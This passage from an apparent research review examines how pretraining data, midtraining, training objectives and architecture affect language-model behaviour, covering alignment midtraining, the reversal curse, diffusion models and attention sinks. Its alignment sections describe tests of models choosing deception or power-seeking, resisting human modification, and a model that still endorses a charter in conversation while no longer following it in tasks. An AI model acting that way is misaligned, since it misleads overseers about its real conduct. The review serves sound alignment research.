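Part of the improvement may have started before post-training. In the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, this model's misalignment rate dropped substantially, although it was still receiving misaligned documents at the same rate. Tice and colleagues couldn't explain the drop. This model and the unfiltered model also came from separate pretraining runs, one for each, with the data in different orders. The models that received documents late are easier to compare with the unfiltered model because they share its pretraining checkpoint.

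The table also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the models that saw synthetic documents throughout training received about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the others received about 500 million. Aligned documents added after midtraining did almost as well in the end as those spread over the whole run, which is impressive given that they contained about one-eleventh as many tokens.

The study's questions only require a model to choose between two written options, without planning or using tools. A model that chooses well on paper may act differently in a real task. In a separate test, stories with friendly AI characters helped much less than synthetic documents about the high-stakes decisions in the questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that the close match between those documents and the questions may be the main reason for the difference.

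### Values from the first token or only at the end

In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) tested timing more directly. They inserted reflections into about 10 percent of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. In each reflection, an AI persona comments in the first person on the text so far, following a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and harm. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55 percent of the corpus.

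The main models have 3 billion parameters. One was trained on the reflections from the start of pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. Two comparison models were trained without reflections, and one of these also didn't learn from harmful documents. For that model, Minder and colleagues kept the harmful documents in the batches but left them out of the loss, so that the batches still matched the other runs. They also prevented the models from using a reflection to predict the text after it, so the reflections didn't change the context in which the models learned to predict ordinary text.

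All five models then went through the same SFT on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the style of the persona. On a multiple-choice test of the constitution, the model with reflections from the start scored 66.7 percent and the ordinary model scored 55.2 percent. On moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted, the model with reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the model that saw reflections only in midtraining. Adding reflections only in midtraining did not help on the dilemmas, but it was enough to improve resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), where the midtraining model did at least as well as the one with reflections from the start.

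One category of dilemma went the other way. The ordinary model was the least likely to resist human attempts to modify it.

#### The effect depends on the fine-tuning data

Most of the difference between the models appeared only after SFT. At the end of pretraining, the model trained with reflections from the start scored 52.1 percent on the constitution test and the ordinary model scored 49.3, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On the dilemmas, the gap was 2.8 points before SFT and 18.2 after.

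The SFT also had to use the persona's style. When Minder and colleagues used the same prompts with ordinary answers, the reflections no longer gave a clear advantage on the dilemmas. The pretraining data and the SFT style therefore interact, in the sense of the two-by-two design. A researcher who used only the ordinary SFT set would have concluded that the pretraining data barely affected these choices. Using only the ordinary base model would have led them to underestimate the effect of the persona-style SFT.

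Another experiment gives better evidence that some of what the model learned came from pretraining. Minder and colleagues removed from the SFT data every example that cited one article of the constitution, then tested the models on prompts that called for that article. Averaged over five articles, the model with reflections from the start cited the missing article 21 percent as often as it did after the full SFT. The ordinary model never cited it, because it had never seen the article.

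The timing comparison is also confounded. Midtraining sequences with reflections held one document each and were mostly padding, so this stage took about 73,000 steps instead of the usual 25,000. The learning rate was also falling during midtraining, whereas the model that had reflections from the start was trained on most of them at the peak rate. Late reflections may have worked less well because of these settings as well as their timing. The published confidence intervals cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

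### How 164 examples overturned a midtrained preference

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) asked what happens when later training conflicts with what a model learned in midtraining. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading voyages to crews. The dispatcher can either choose the cheapest crew or follow a charter, which gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year and has further rules for ties.

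The main experiment used three copies of the base version of GLM-4.5-Air, a 110B model. One was midtrained on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary text. Another was midtrained on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit, and a control copy on ordinary text only. After general instruction training, each copy was fine-tuned on 8,192 assignments where following the charter and choosing the lowest price meant picking the same crew, then tested on assignments where they meant picking different crews.

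Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2 percent) with ones that favored one of the two motives, and repeated the fine-tuning. Each cell below shows the percentage of test assignments that followed the charter, then the percentage that went to the cheapest crew. The remaining answers named another crew or were unreadable.

| Midtraining documents | No conflicting examples | 164 favor the cheapest crew | 164 favor the charter |
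|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90 / 7 | 13 / 82 | 92 / 5 |
| Ordinary text only | 37 / 55 | 5 / 92 | 77 / 9 |
| Profit | 5 / 92 | 0 / 62 | 38 / 46 |

The 164 examples cut the charter-trained model's preference from 90 to 13 percent. The control model's preference also fell, from 37 to 5 percent, so the effect of charter midtraining shrank from 53 percentage points to 8.

The conflicting data were stronger evidence than their 2 percent share suggests. These 164 examples were the only ones that favored one motive over the other, since the other 8,028 fit both equally well, and they had the same format as the test. In another run, 10 percent of the examples favored each motive and 80 percent fit both. This balanced evidence also removed most of the effect of midtraining.

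The table shows an exception to Baines and colleagues' claim that a tiny amount of competing data "erases the effects" of midtraining. Before training on any examples favoring the charter, the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 37 points more often than the control did. With 164 such examples, both models chose it much less often, but the gap was still 37 points. The exception may be specific to this model, since the same gap in Gemma 3 27B shrank from 37 points to 6. Most of these results come from a single training run per combination.

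#### Knowing the charter and following it

After the 164 examples, the charter-trained model usually chose the cheapest crew. It could still explain the charter, and it endorsed following rules over maximizing profit about as often as before, so a conversation with it would not have revealed the change in its choices.

The content of the midtraining documents also mattered. About half of them normally included worked examples of a dispatcher applying the charter. In Gemma 3 12B, midtraining on this mix raised the model's charter choices from 22 to 65 percent after fine-tuning without conflict. When Baines and colleagues used only documents that described the charter, the figure was 37 percent. Part of the rise to 65 percent therefore probably came from the worked examples rather than from an understanding of the charter's principles.

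Midtraining also carried over only partly to rules that fine-tuning didn't demonstrate. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air only on choices that followed the charter, but left out cases that depended on two of the charter's seven rules for choosing a crew. On tests of those two rules, the charter-trained model was right 53 percent of the time and the control 19 percent. Both models learned the other five rules almost perfectly, even though the control's midtraining hadn't covered them.

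### Where the three studies conflict

The studies differ in the text they added, the training that followed and the tests they used, so several of their apparent conflicts are differences in what they measured.

| | Added text | Later training | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | Documents about AI systems making high-stakes choices | General SFT and DPO | Two-option questions about similar choices |
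| Minder and colleagues | First-person reflections on ordinary documents | SFT in the persona's style | Constitution questions, moral dilemmas and jailbreaks |
| Baines and colleagues | Documents about an invented charter or profit motive | General SFT, then examples of the task | Task decisions in which the motives conflict |

The studies disagree most clearly about late training. Minder and colleagues found that reflections added only in midtraining didn't improve choices in moral dilemmas. Tice and colleagues found that aligned documents added only in midtraining lowered the rate of misaligned choices after post-training from 29 to 22 percent, even on questions without matching documents. Adding them after midtraining lowered the rate to 13 percent. Minder and colleagues added about 2.7 billion tokens in midtraining and Tice and colleagues only 500 million, so the amount of added text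 is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

The content of the text is a more likely explanation. The documents of Tice and colleagues show AI systems making the kinds of choices the test covers. The reflections are comments on web pages, so a model must apply their values to a new kind of situation. Early exposure may matter more when the text is less like the test. Nobody has yet tried both kinds of text at both points in training, with the same post-training and the same questions.

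The studies also seem to disagree about whether the effects last. Both Tice and colleagues and Minder and colleagues report that the benefits of early data survive later training, whereas Baines and colleagues found them fragile. But the later training in the first two studies rarely contradicted what the models had learned. Tice and colleagues' safety data mostly concerned misuse by users, while their test questions were about AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. Minder and colleagues' SFT data supported the persona. When they trained their finished models further on chemistry, alignment fell in all of them, but the models trained on reflections from the start kept their lead on values. However, unrelated training like this is easier to withstand than examples of the opposite behavior.

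Baines and colleagues didn't pretrain any models from scratch, so their results don't show whether a preference learned from the start of pretraining would be as fragile. This could be tested by repeating their experiment, with the same 164 conflicting examples, on a model whose pretraining data included text about the charter throughout.

The type of test may matter as much as the timing. Baines and colleagues' models kept endorsing the charter in conversation after they had stopped following it in work tasks. The other two studies used questions about hypothetical choices, which might miss the same kind of change.

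### Replacing SFT with reinforcement learning

Neither Tice and colleagues nor Minder and colleagues tested reinforcement learning, which most developers now use heavily. Baines and colleagues tested it with Gemma 4 26B. They midtrained the base model and added the resulting change in weights to the public assistant. They then used reinforcement learning to train the resulting model on assignments where following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same choice, so the reward favored neither motive.

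With SFT on those assignments, charter midtraining had a clear effect. The main text reports a 34-point difference, but the full results show 20 points, with 40 percent charter choices against 20 percent for the control. With reinforcement learning and no written reasoning, the effect was only 8 points, and all the models ended up choosing the cheapest crew somewhat more than half the time. When the model reasoned first, midtraining had a moderate effect before reinforcement learning and a slightly smaller one afterward. In its reasoning, the charter-trained model often considered the charter's criteria, and sometimes quoted the charter word for word, before choosing the cheapest crew anyway.

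In both this study and *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning drew models toward one of several ways they already had of earning the reward. The results may look like opposites because in *Echo Chamber*, reinforcement learning amplified what the model had learned in pretraining. The dispatcher usually came to favor the lowest price, possibly because adding up a few costs is easier than applying the charter's rules in order, although the study didn't test this. Text from an earlier stage may therefore keep its influence through reinforcement learning when it offers a reliable way to earn the reward, and have less influence when another method works as well.

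Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Baines and colleagues cite Anthropic research in which the effects of training on documents about a constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI research in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear during training on reasoning.

### What a change of data can rule out

These experiments hold the training objective fixed and change only one part of the recipe, the pretraining data. Documents making up about 1 percent of the training text lowered the rate of misaligned choices in Tice and colleagues' base models from 45 to 9 percent. Pythia's larger models became less biased when only the pronouns in the training data changed. Neither behavior can come from the objective alone, because both changed while the objective stayed the same.

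The conclusion applies only to the behaviors tested. Tice and colleagues' questions don't show that a model's tendency to seek power during a long task also depends on what it has read about AI. Adding text also doesn't show where a behavior came from in an ordinary model, because aligned documents can lower the rate of misaligned choices whatever caused those choices. Filtering is better evidence of the cause because it removes text that ordinary models do see, and it lowered the rate from 45 to 31 percent. But the filter also removed some documents for other reasons and replaced them with repeats.

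A failure to change a behavior is weaker evidence than a success, because a behavior that resists one change of data may still respond to another. On the questions without matching documents, misaligned documents left the rate at 40 percent, but aligned documents cut it to 6 percent. Attributing a behavior to the training objective would therefore require many such failures and a test with a different objective. All the models in these experiments learned to predict the next token, so the results can't show how much that objective contributed.

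## What happens when the training objective itself changes?

The direct test of whether a behavior comes from the pretraining objective is to change only the objective. Released suites such as Pythia, OLMo and Apertus don't allow this test, because all their base models were trained to predict the next token, including the one behind the RL-Zero models. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) describes next-token prediction as still dominant. A developer who wants a strong model has little reason to pretrain a second one with a less proven objective, so most of the evidence comes from small models and behaviors that are simple to measure.

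Even a controlled comparison of training objectives tends to change the architecture too. A next-token model needs a causal mask, which stops each position in the text from attending to later positions. Without it, the model could copy the token it has to predict. The main alternative objective hides some tokens and trains the model to fill them in. Because the target tokens are hidden, such a model can attend in both directions, and usually does. A difference between the two models may therefore come from the training objective or from the attention mask.

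### The reversal curse

Researchers have studied one failure under several objectives. A next-token model that learns "A is B" often can't answer a question that leads from B to A. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 and Llama models on invented facts, such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases with the same order. When the description came first in training, the largest GPT-3 model could name the right person from the description 96.7 percent of the time, but it could give the right description from the name only 0.1 percent of the time. When the name came first in training, the model scored 50 percent in the trained order and 0 in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name from the dataset.

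The models could reverse a fact when it appeared in the prompt, so they weren't failing at the logic. The reversal curse persisted when Berglund and colleagues varied the training recipe by using larger models, other training settings, more data and extra facts shown in both orders. Tracing the curse to the training objective also requires testing whether it changes with the objective, and they left open whether models with other objectives have it.

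The next-token loss gives a reason to expect the curse. For a text in which A comes before B, it trains the two terms on the right:

$$\log p(A, B) = \log p(A) + \log p(B \mid A)$$

The reverse question needs a different probability, which follows from Bayes' rule:

$$p(A \mid B) = \frac{p(B \mid A)\,p(A)}{p(B)}$$

Suppose one sentence in 10,000 starts with name A, and description B always follows A and no other name. Then $p(B \mid A)$ is 1 and $p(A)$ and $p(B)$ are both 0.0001, so $p(A \mid B)$ is also 1. What the model has learned implies that A is the right answer when B comes first, but nothing in the loss trains the network to produce A in that case.

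#### Filling in hidden tokens

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) proposed that the training objective contributes to the reversal curse, and set out to compare next-token models with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. But models from different developers differ in much more than their objective.

In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained their own models to compare next-token prediction with two objectives in which the model predicts hidden tokens. One hides a fixed share of each text, as BERT does, and the other hides a randomly chosen share between 0 and 100 percent each time. The table gives accuracy in the trained order, then in reverse. The first task uses pairs of made-up token sequences, the second asks for the names and birth dates of 10,000 invented people, and the third uses facts from Wikipedia.

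| Training | Token pairs | Invented people | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 14 / 4.3 |
| Next token, with each text also reversed token by token | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | Not reported |
| Hidden tokens, fixed share | 21 / 22 | 8 / 8 | 3.4 / 2.7 |
| Hidden tokens, random share | 100 / 100 | 100 / 68 | 11 / 7.9 |

On the first two tasks, the random share removed most or all of the curse. On Wikipedia the gain was small, and the model did slightly worse than the next-token model in the trained order.

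The fixed share failed whether it was low or high. If a name has four tokens and training hides 15 percent of tokens, it hides all four only about once in 2,000 times, so the model rarely has to produce the whole name. With a random share, it hides all four one time in five. Hiding 85 percent would hide the whole name more often, but it would usually hide the clue to the name as well.

The fixed-share models failed even though they could also read in both directions, so two-way reading is evidently not enough. This helps separate the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. Kitouni and colleagues also repeated their experiments with a single architecture for all objectives and report consistent results, although the next-token version still had a causal mask. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested masked training in decoder-only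 models, which normally have a causal mask, and found that it can reduce the curse there too. They conclude that a model can retrieve an entity in reverse only if training made it predict that entity. This suggests that the choice of prediction targets matters more than the direction of reading.

Training length also matters. On the invented people, reverse accuracy was still rising after 20,000 steps, long after accuracy in the trained order had reached 100 percent. In a shorter experiment, changing the objective could have appeared to have little effect.

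Kitouni and colleagues found a similar contrast in a small planning puzzle. The model is given two paths from a starting point and has to write out the one that ends at a given goal. Next-token models scored 50 percent, the same as guessing the first step, while the model trained with a random share of tokens hidden scored 100 percent. During training, next-token models are always given the correct path so far, so each later step only requires looking up which point follows the previous one.

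#### Diffusion language models

Masked diffusion models apply the random-share objective to ordinary language modeling. They write by starting from a fully hidden text and filling it in over several steps. If $t$ is the share of tokens to hide and $x_t$ is the text that remains, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_t)\right]$$

where the average runs over texts, values of $t$ and choices of tokens to hide.

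In *Scaling up Masked Diffusion Models on Text*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 1.1B diffusion model on the data of Berglund and colleagues. Given a description, the model found the name 97 percent of the time in the trained order and 92 percent in reverse. Going from name to description was harder, and it scored 49 percent in the trained order and 37 percent in reverse. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and T5 both scored 0 in reverse on both tasks. T5 had been pretrained to fill in missing passages, but this evidently doesn't enable a model to reverse new facts it learns later.

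The same study included next-token and diffusion models that differed only in the causal mask and the extra token that marks a gap. The reversal test didn't use these matched models and instead used GPT-3, Llama 2 and T5 for comparison. A better-matched test measured how well two 220M-parameter models, trained on a corpus released in 2023, predicted web pages from early 2024. The next-token model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 17.3 to 27.0, and the diffusion model's rose from 18.0 to 24.1.

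But the diffusion model had needed 16 times as much computing power to reach a similar error on the original corpus. When one model learns more slowly because of its objective, a researcher can match the two models on compute or on quality, but not both. The extra training could explain part of the diffusion model's advantage on newer text.

Nie, Zhu and colleagues trained a larger model, LLaDA 8B, on 2.3 trillion tokens (*Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2025). They gave it lines from famous Chinese poems and asked for the next or previous line.

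| Model | Previous line | Next line | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | 42.4% | 48.8% | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.0% | 75.9% | 37.9 |
| GPT-4o | 34.3% | 82.7% | 48.4 |

LLaDA's scores on the next and previous lines are much closer together than Qwen's, but mostly because LLaDA is much worse at giving the next line. It beats Qwen by only 4.4 points on the previous line. The models also trained on different data, and nobody outside the companies knows how often the poems appeared in that data in each order. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with invented facts.

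LLaDA is more informative about behaviors that persisted when the training objective changed. It scored 65.9 percent on MMLU, against 65.4 percent for Llama 3 8B, and could follow instructions and hold a conversation after supervised fine-tuning. Those abilities therefore don't depend on next-token prediction, even though every earlier model of comparable strength was trained that way.

### How the architecture contributes

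Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that learning to use context from both sides during masked training does not fully explain these results. Hiding the first part of "A is B" gives "___ is B", which trains the model to find A when B is to the right of the gap. The reverse question is "B is ___", where B is to the left. Nothing in the objective ensures that learning the first helps with the second.

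Their explanation depends on how a transformer stores and retrieves information. In a model with one attention layer, the score for answer A at gap $i$ is

$$z_A = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, Y_{A,x_k}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the attention that the gap pays to the token at position $k$, and $Y_{A,x_k}$ is how strongly that token supports A as the answer. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Most current models use relative positional encodings, which let position affect how much attention a token gets but not the information it passes on. The value of $Y_{A,B}$ is therefore the same whether B stands to the left or the right of the gap.
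2. Training on "___ is B" raises $Y_{A,B}$ and lowers the support that B gives to other answers.
3. The reverse question can use this stored link only if the gap also attends to B on its other side. Under certain statistical assumptions, the attention scores for the two arrangements are positively correlated with RoPE, the most common relative encoding. With another encoding, ALiBi, the correlation is perfect.
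4. A small training step that strengthens the stored link therefore also improves the answer to the reverse question.

Next-token training on "A is B" uses A as context and B as the target, so it raises $Y_{B,A}$ but leaves $Y_{A,B}$ unchanged. The model's prediction of A from B therefore stays at chance.

To test this account, Jeon and colleagues trained one-layer models on short sequences and changed only the positional encoding. Absolute encodings add position to the token itself, so the stored link is no longer independent of where B stands. The results are for sequences of ten tokens:

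| Model | Trained order | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Masked, absolute encoding | 98.3% | 11.5% |
| Masked, RoPE | 99.3% | 43.1% |
| Masked, ALiBi | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Next-token | 99.8% | 0.0% |

With the masked objective fixed, switching from absolute encodings to RoPE raised reverse accuracy from 11.5 to 99.8 percent. But RoPE alone isn't enough. In a larger test, Llama 3.1 8B, which also uses RoPE, answered only 2.8 percent of reversed questions after fine-tuning on facts in one order, while LLaDA answered 81.5 percent. In terms of the two-by-two design, objective and architecture interact, so testing masked training only with absolute encodings would have badly underestimated how much the objective can improve reverse accuracy.

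The larger test also comes closer to isolating the objective by including two models that share most of their history. Dream 7B is a diffusion model whose developers started from Qwen2.5 and continued training with a masked objective. It answered 35 percent of the reversed questions, against 2.3 percent for Qwen2.5 7B. The objective isn't the only difference, because Dream also received more training and has no causal mask. Jeon and colleagues suggest that Dream does worse than LLaDA because some effects of its initial left-to-right training remain.

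The proofs cover only one-layer models and don't predict how accurate a large model will be. They also don't explain how a model learns that "parent of" is the inverse of "child of". Probes by Coda-Forno and colleagues suggest that models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries, which seems to conflict with the idea of shared storage. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because $Y_{A,B}$ and $Y_{B,A}$ are also separate entries in the one-layer theory, where the two word orders share the link from B to A.

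### Changing the order of the data instead

*Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) keeps the next-token loss. The method splits each text into chunks and reverses their order, keeping the words within each chunk in their original order. The model then trains on both the original and reversed texts. On invented facts, accuracy at recalling them in reverse rose from 0 to between 70 and 100 percent. Using the method in pretraining didn't harm ordinary prediction.

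Chunks such as names must stay whole when text is reversed. In Kitouni and colleagues' experiments, reversing text token by token left reverse accuracy at 0, because a model trained that way learns to write names backwards. But even reversing whole names led a next-token model to name the wrong party 44 percent of the time in a test with one-way relations, until the researchers marked the reversed passages.

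*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) also reduces the reversal curse by changing only the training data. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the curse to the way transformers represent concepts. They overcome it with a design that predicts internal representations, without specially augmented data or two-way attention.

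Reverse training removes most of the reversal curse by changing the data while keeping the same loss, so by the strict definition the curse comes partly from the recipe. But the loss and the order of the text jointly determine which tokens a model learns to predict from which others. When each fact appeared in only one order, the curse persisted through every recipe variation that Berglund and colleagues tried, and it disappeared or shrank when the objective changed. Future next-token models are likely to show the curse for facts that mostly appear in one order, unless the developer rearranges the data.

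### Attention sinks: changing one factor at a time

Many attention heads in a typical language model put a large share of their attention on the first token, even when it carries no useful meaning. Researchers call this an attention sink.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) found attention sinks in every family of next-token models they examined, from a Pythia model with 14 million parameters to Llama 3 8B, where 99 percent of heads had one. Post-training hardly changed that percentage. A researcher comparing only released models might well have attributed sinks to the training objective, next-token prediction.

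Gu and colleagues instead pretrained a series of models with about 60 million parameters on 5 billion tokens, varying the optimization, data, loss and architecture separately. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30 percent of its attention on average. Some of their results are below, with the validation loss to check whether the model still worked.

| Change | Heads with a sink on the first token | Validation loss |
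|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| Weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| Weight decay raised to 5 | 0.0% | 5.24 |
| ALiBi instead of RoPE | 20.8% | 3.71 |
| A learned extra slot for attention | 0.0% | 3.72 |
| Sigmoid attention, not normalized | 0.4% | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid attention, normalized | 30.2% | 3.74 |

Very strong weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, removed the sink by ruining the model. Training on much less text also removed it. Changes to the loss mostly moved it. When the model could read an opening passage in both directions and had to predict only what followed, the sink appeared somewhere in that passage instead of always on the first token. Changes to the data could also move it. Putting random tokens in the first two positions of every training sequence mostly shifted the sink to the second position. The extra slot also moved the sink, which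 then appeared on the slot in 73 percent of heads.

Only the sigmoid result removed sinks from a model that worked as well as before. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which turns a head's scores $s_j$ into weights that always add up to 1:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Softmax attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing relevant to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. The first token can serve as this sink because it passes on very little information. Sigmoid attention scores each token separately, so a head can give all of them almost nothing. In models with 1 billion parameters, switching to sigmoid attention without normalization reduced the share of heads with a sink from 45.1 to 2.5 percent, while the loss rose from 3.07 to 3.10. When Gu and colleagues made the sigmoid weights add up to 1 again, the sinks returned, which shows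 that the lack of normalization had removed them, not some other property of the sigmoid.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) has since given a theoretical argument for the same link to softmax. The study by Gu and colleagues shows that a behavior can appear in every released model and still depend on an architectural choice those models share. However, they tested only losses based on next-token prediction, so their study doesn't show what happens under a masked objective.

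### Human preferences in pretraining

Researchers have rarely changed the training objective to target behaviors that matter for alignment. In an early attempt, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested five alternatives to ordinary pretraining that were meant to keep a model from learning to imitate offensive comments, personal information and bad code. All five use scores from a reward model, which rates text according to human preferences.

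Conditional training, in which the model learns to predict text given the text's score, worked best overall. The model can then write as if continuing highly rated text. This reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten, including on prompts chosen to provoke it, with little loss of ability. It also worked much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), notes two exceptions. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of badly rated text, held up better against attempts to provoke toxic output, and filtering the data gave better results on a programming test.

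Only some of the five alternatives change the objective as this field usually defines it. Filtering changes only the data. Conditional training adds labels to the text but keeps the next-token loss, so it is also closer to a change of data. Unlikelihood training changes the loss, because it pushes some probabilities down. The results are good evidence that pretraining can reduce undesirable content, but conditional training's success doesn't show that the next-token loss caused that content.

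Later work has mostly kept that loss. The thesis cites a 2023 follow-up by Anil and colleagues, which reduced toxicity by labeling only a fraction of the pretraining data. The more recent experiments with documents about AI and with first-person reflections also changed the text but not the objective.

### Sycophancy, deception and evaluation awareness

No published study appears to have compared sycophancy, deception or honesty in models that differ in their pretraining objective, and the same is probably true of evaluation awareness. Studies that trace sycophancy through open models, such as the one by Yao and colleagues, compare training stages instead. The closest result for a behavioral tendency is the comparison of cognitive biases in OLMo and T5, which differ in data, size and architecture as well as pretraining objective.

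An academic group could run a first test of whether sycophancy depends on the training objective. For their scaling tests, Nie and colleagues trained 1B diffusion and next-token models on the same data with otherwise matching settings. Researchers could fine-tune such a pair on the same conversations, then have a user object to the models' correct answers. The fine-tuning losses would still differ, because LLaDA is trained to fill in hidden tokens during fine-tuning too. A 1B model may also give too few correct answers for the test to work well.

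Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 would cost even less and involve larger models. But if Dream were as sycophantic as Qwen2.5, it might have kept the tendency from its earlier next-token training.

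## How far do results from small open models carry to frontier models?

Most of the controlled experiments described so far used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Frontier models, the most capable ones from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, are much larger, and their developers rely more heavily on reinforcement learning. Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on frontier models, so they have to judge which parts of a small-model result are likely to apply to them.

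An effect found in a small model may also appear in a frontier model, but differ in size or arise at a different training stage. Karouzos and colleagues found that Olmo 3 7B Think's answers lost 62 percent of the base model's diversity in post-training, nearly all of it during SFT. A frontier model's answers might also become less varied, but by 20 percent, and mostly during reinforcement learning. The 7B result would then still be a reliable guide to whether answers narrow, but a developer who used it to decide how to restore the variety would change SFT instead of reinforcement learning.

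### Do small models identify the better training data?

The largest direct test of whether small experiments correctly predict the direction of an effect at larger scale compares pretraining datasets. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) pretrained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. The corpora include well-known web collections and variants with one source removed or a different quality filter. Full runs used about 100 tokens per parameter, but below 1 billion parameters, two of the three seeds for each corpus and size stopped early. Fixed rules determined the other settings at each size, so full runs of the same size differ only in their data and seed.

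Magnusson and colleagues wanted to know how often a developer who compared two corpora with small models would pick the one that works better at 1 billion parameters. For a pair of corpora $A$ and $B$, let $y_A$ and $y_B$ be the average scores of the 1B models over three seeds, and $\hat{y}_A$ and $\hat{y}_B$ the scores predicted from smaller models. Decision accuracy is the share of pairs for which the prediction names the right winner:

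$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}|}\sum_{(A,B)\in\mathcal{P}} \mathbb{I}\big[\operatorname{sign}(\hat{y}_A-\hat{y}_B)=\operatorname{sign}(y_A-y_B)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of all pairs, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 when the two signs match and 0 otherwise. Ranking the corpora by the scores of 150M models ordered about 80 percent of the pairs correctly, or roughly 240 of 300, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Training a 150M model here takes about 2 percent of the compute of a 1B model, because compute grows with the square of model size when the number of training tokens grows in proportion to it.

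Decision accuracy measures only the direction of the gap between two corpora. A small experiment that predicts a gap of 1 point counts as correct even if the real gap is 10. Many of the roughly 60 wrong predictions probably involved pairs of about equally good corpora, since the standard deviation between seeds at 1B was as high as 2 points for some corpora.

The average also hides large differences between benchmarks. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the 1B models gave reliable rankings. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, small models were uninformative up to a certain amount of compute and then became steadily more useful. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only models that predicted the winner better than trivially were 1B models partway through training. So when a change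 of data has no effect in a small model, the model may be too small to show it.

A more elaborate approach is to fit a curve to the results of several small models and extend it to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this, and none gave better decisions for the same compute than ranking models of a single size. Changing the measurement helped more. When they measured the probability of the correct answer instead of whether the model ranked it first, five benchmarks became more than 80 percent predictable with 0.01 percent of the target's compute. Researchers who study a tendency such as sycophancy in small models should probably measure probabilities too, because a real shift can be too small to change the chosen answer.

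These benchmarks test capabilities, and larger models generally get more answers right. There is less reason to expect a tendency such as sycophancy to change steadily with scale, because a more capable model could be better both at noticing what a user wants to hear and at defending a correct answer. The range of scale is also modest. The 1B models used about 44 times as much compute as the 150M models, but pretraining Olmo 3 32B took roughly 1,800 times as much as pretraining one of the 1B models.

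The models are public, so outsiders could test them for a tendency without pretraining anything. Two of the corpora are versions of Dolma, an Allen Institute collection, one without Reddit and one without the Flan instruction data. Perez and colleagues suggested that base models learn from online discussions to side with users, and running their opinion test on these models would help check that. It would also show whether the ranking of corpora by sycophancy at 150M parameters predicts the ranking at 1B, provided that such small models give meaningful answers.

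### Cases where the larger model gave a different answer

The stage that appears responsible for an effect can change between two sizes of the same family. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured how narrow a model's outputs are with the branching factor:

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\,H(Y_{1:N}\mid x)\right)$$

where $H$ is the entropy, or total uncertainty, of the model's $N$-token output $Y_{1:N}$ for prompt $x$. A branching factor of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. On a story-writing task, SFT lowered the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3 percent and DPO lowered it by 20.5 percent. In the 13B model, SFT lowered it by 14.9 percent and DPO by 25.6.

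Both stages narrowed the outputs at both sizes, but the stage that narrowed them more differed between the sizes. Size may not be the reason, because the two models' recipes also differ, for instance in learning rate and amount of midtraining, and the comparison covers only one model of each size and one task. Yang, Li and Holtzman mention the training recipe as well as scale. They also measured a separate public pipeline, in which SFT cut the branching factor from 4.05 to 2.35, and either DPO or PPO, a reinforcement learning method, cut it a little further, to 2.17. They describe this as consistent with OLMo 2, but it resembles only the 7B model.

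The effect had the same direction across a much wider range of models. In Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, base models usually had a branching factor two to five times that of their post-trained versions, and post-training affected it more than model size did. The difference was smallest in OLMo 2. A researcher who chose OLMo 2 for its checkpoints would therefore correctly predict that post-training lowers the branching factor of other models, but would probably underestimate by how much.

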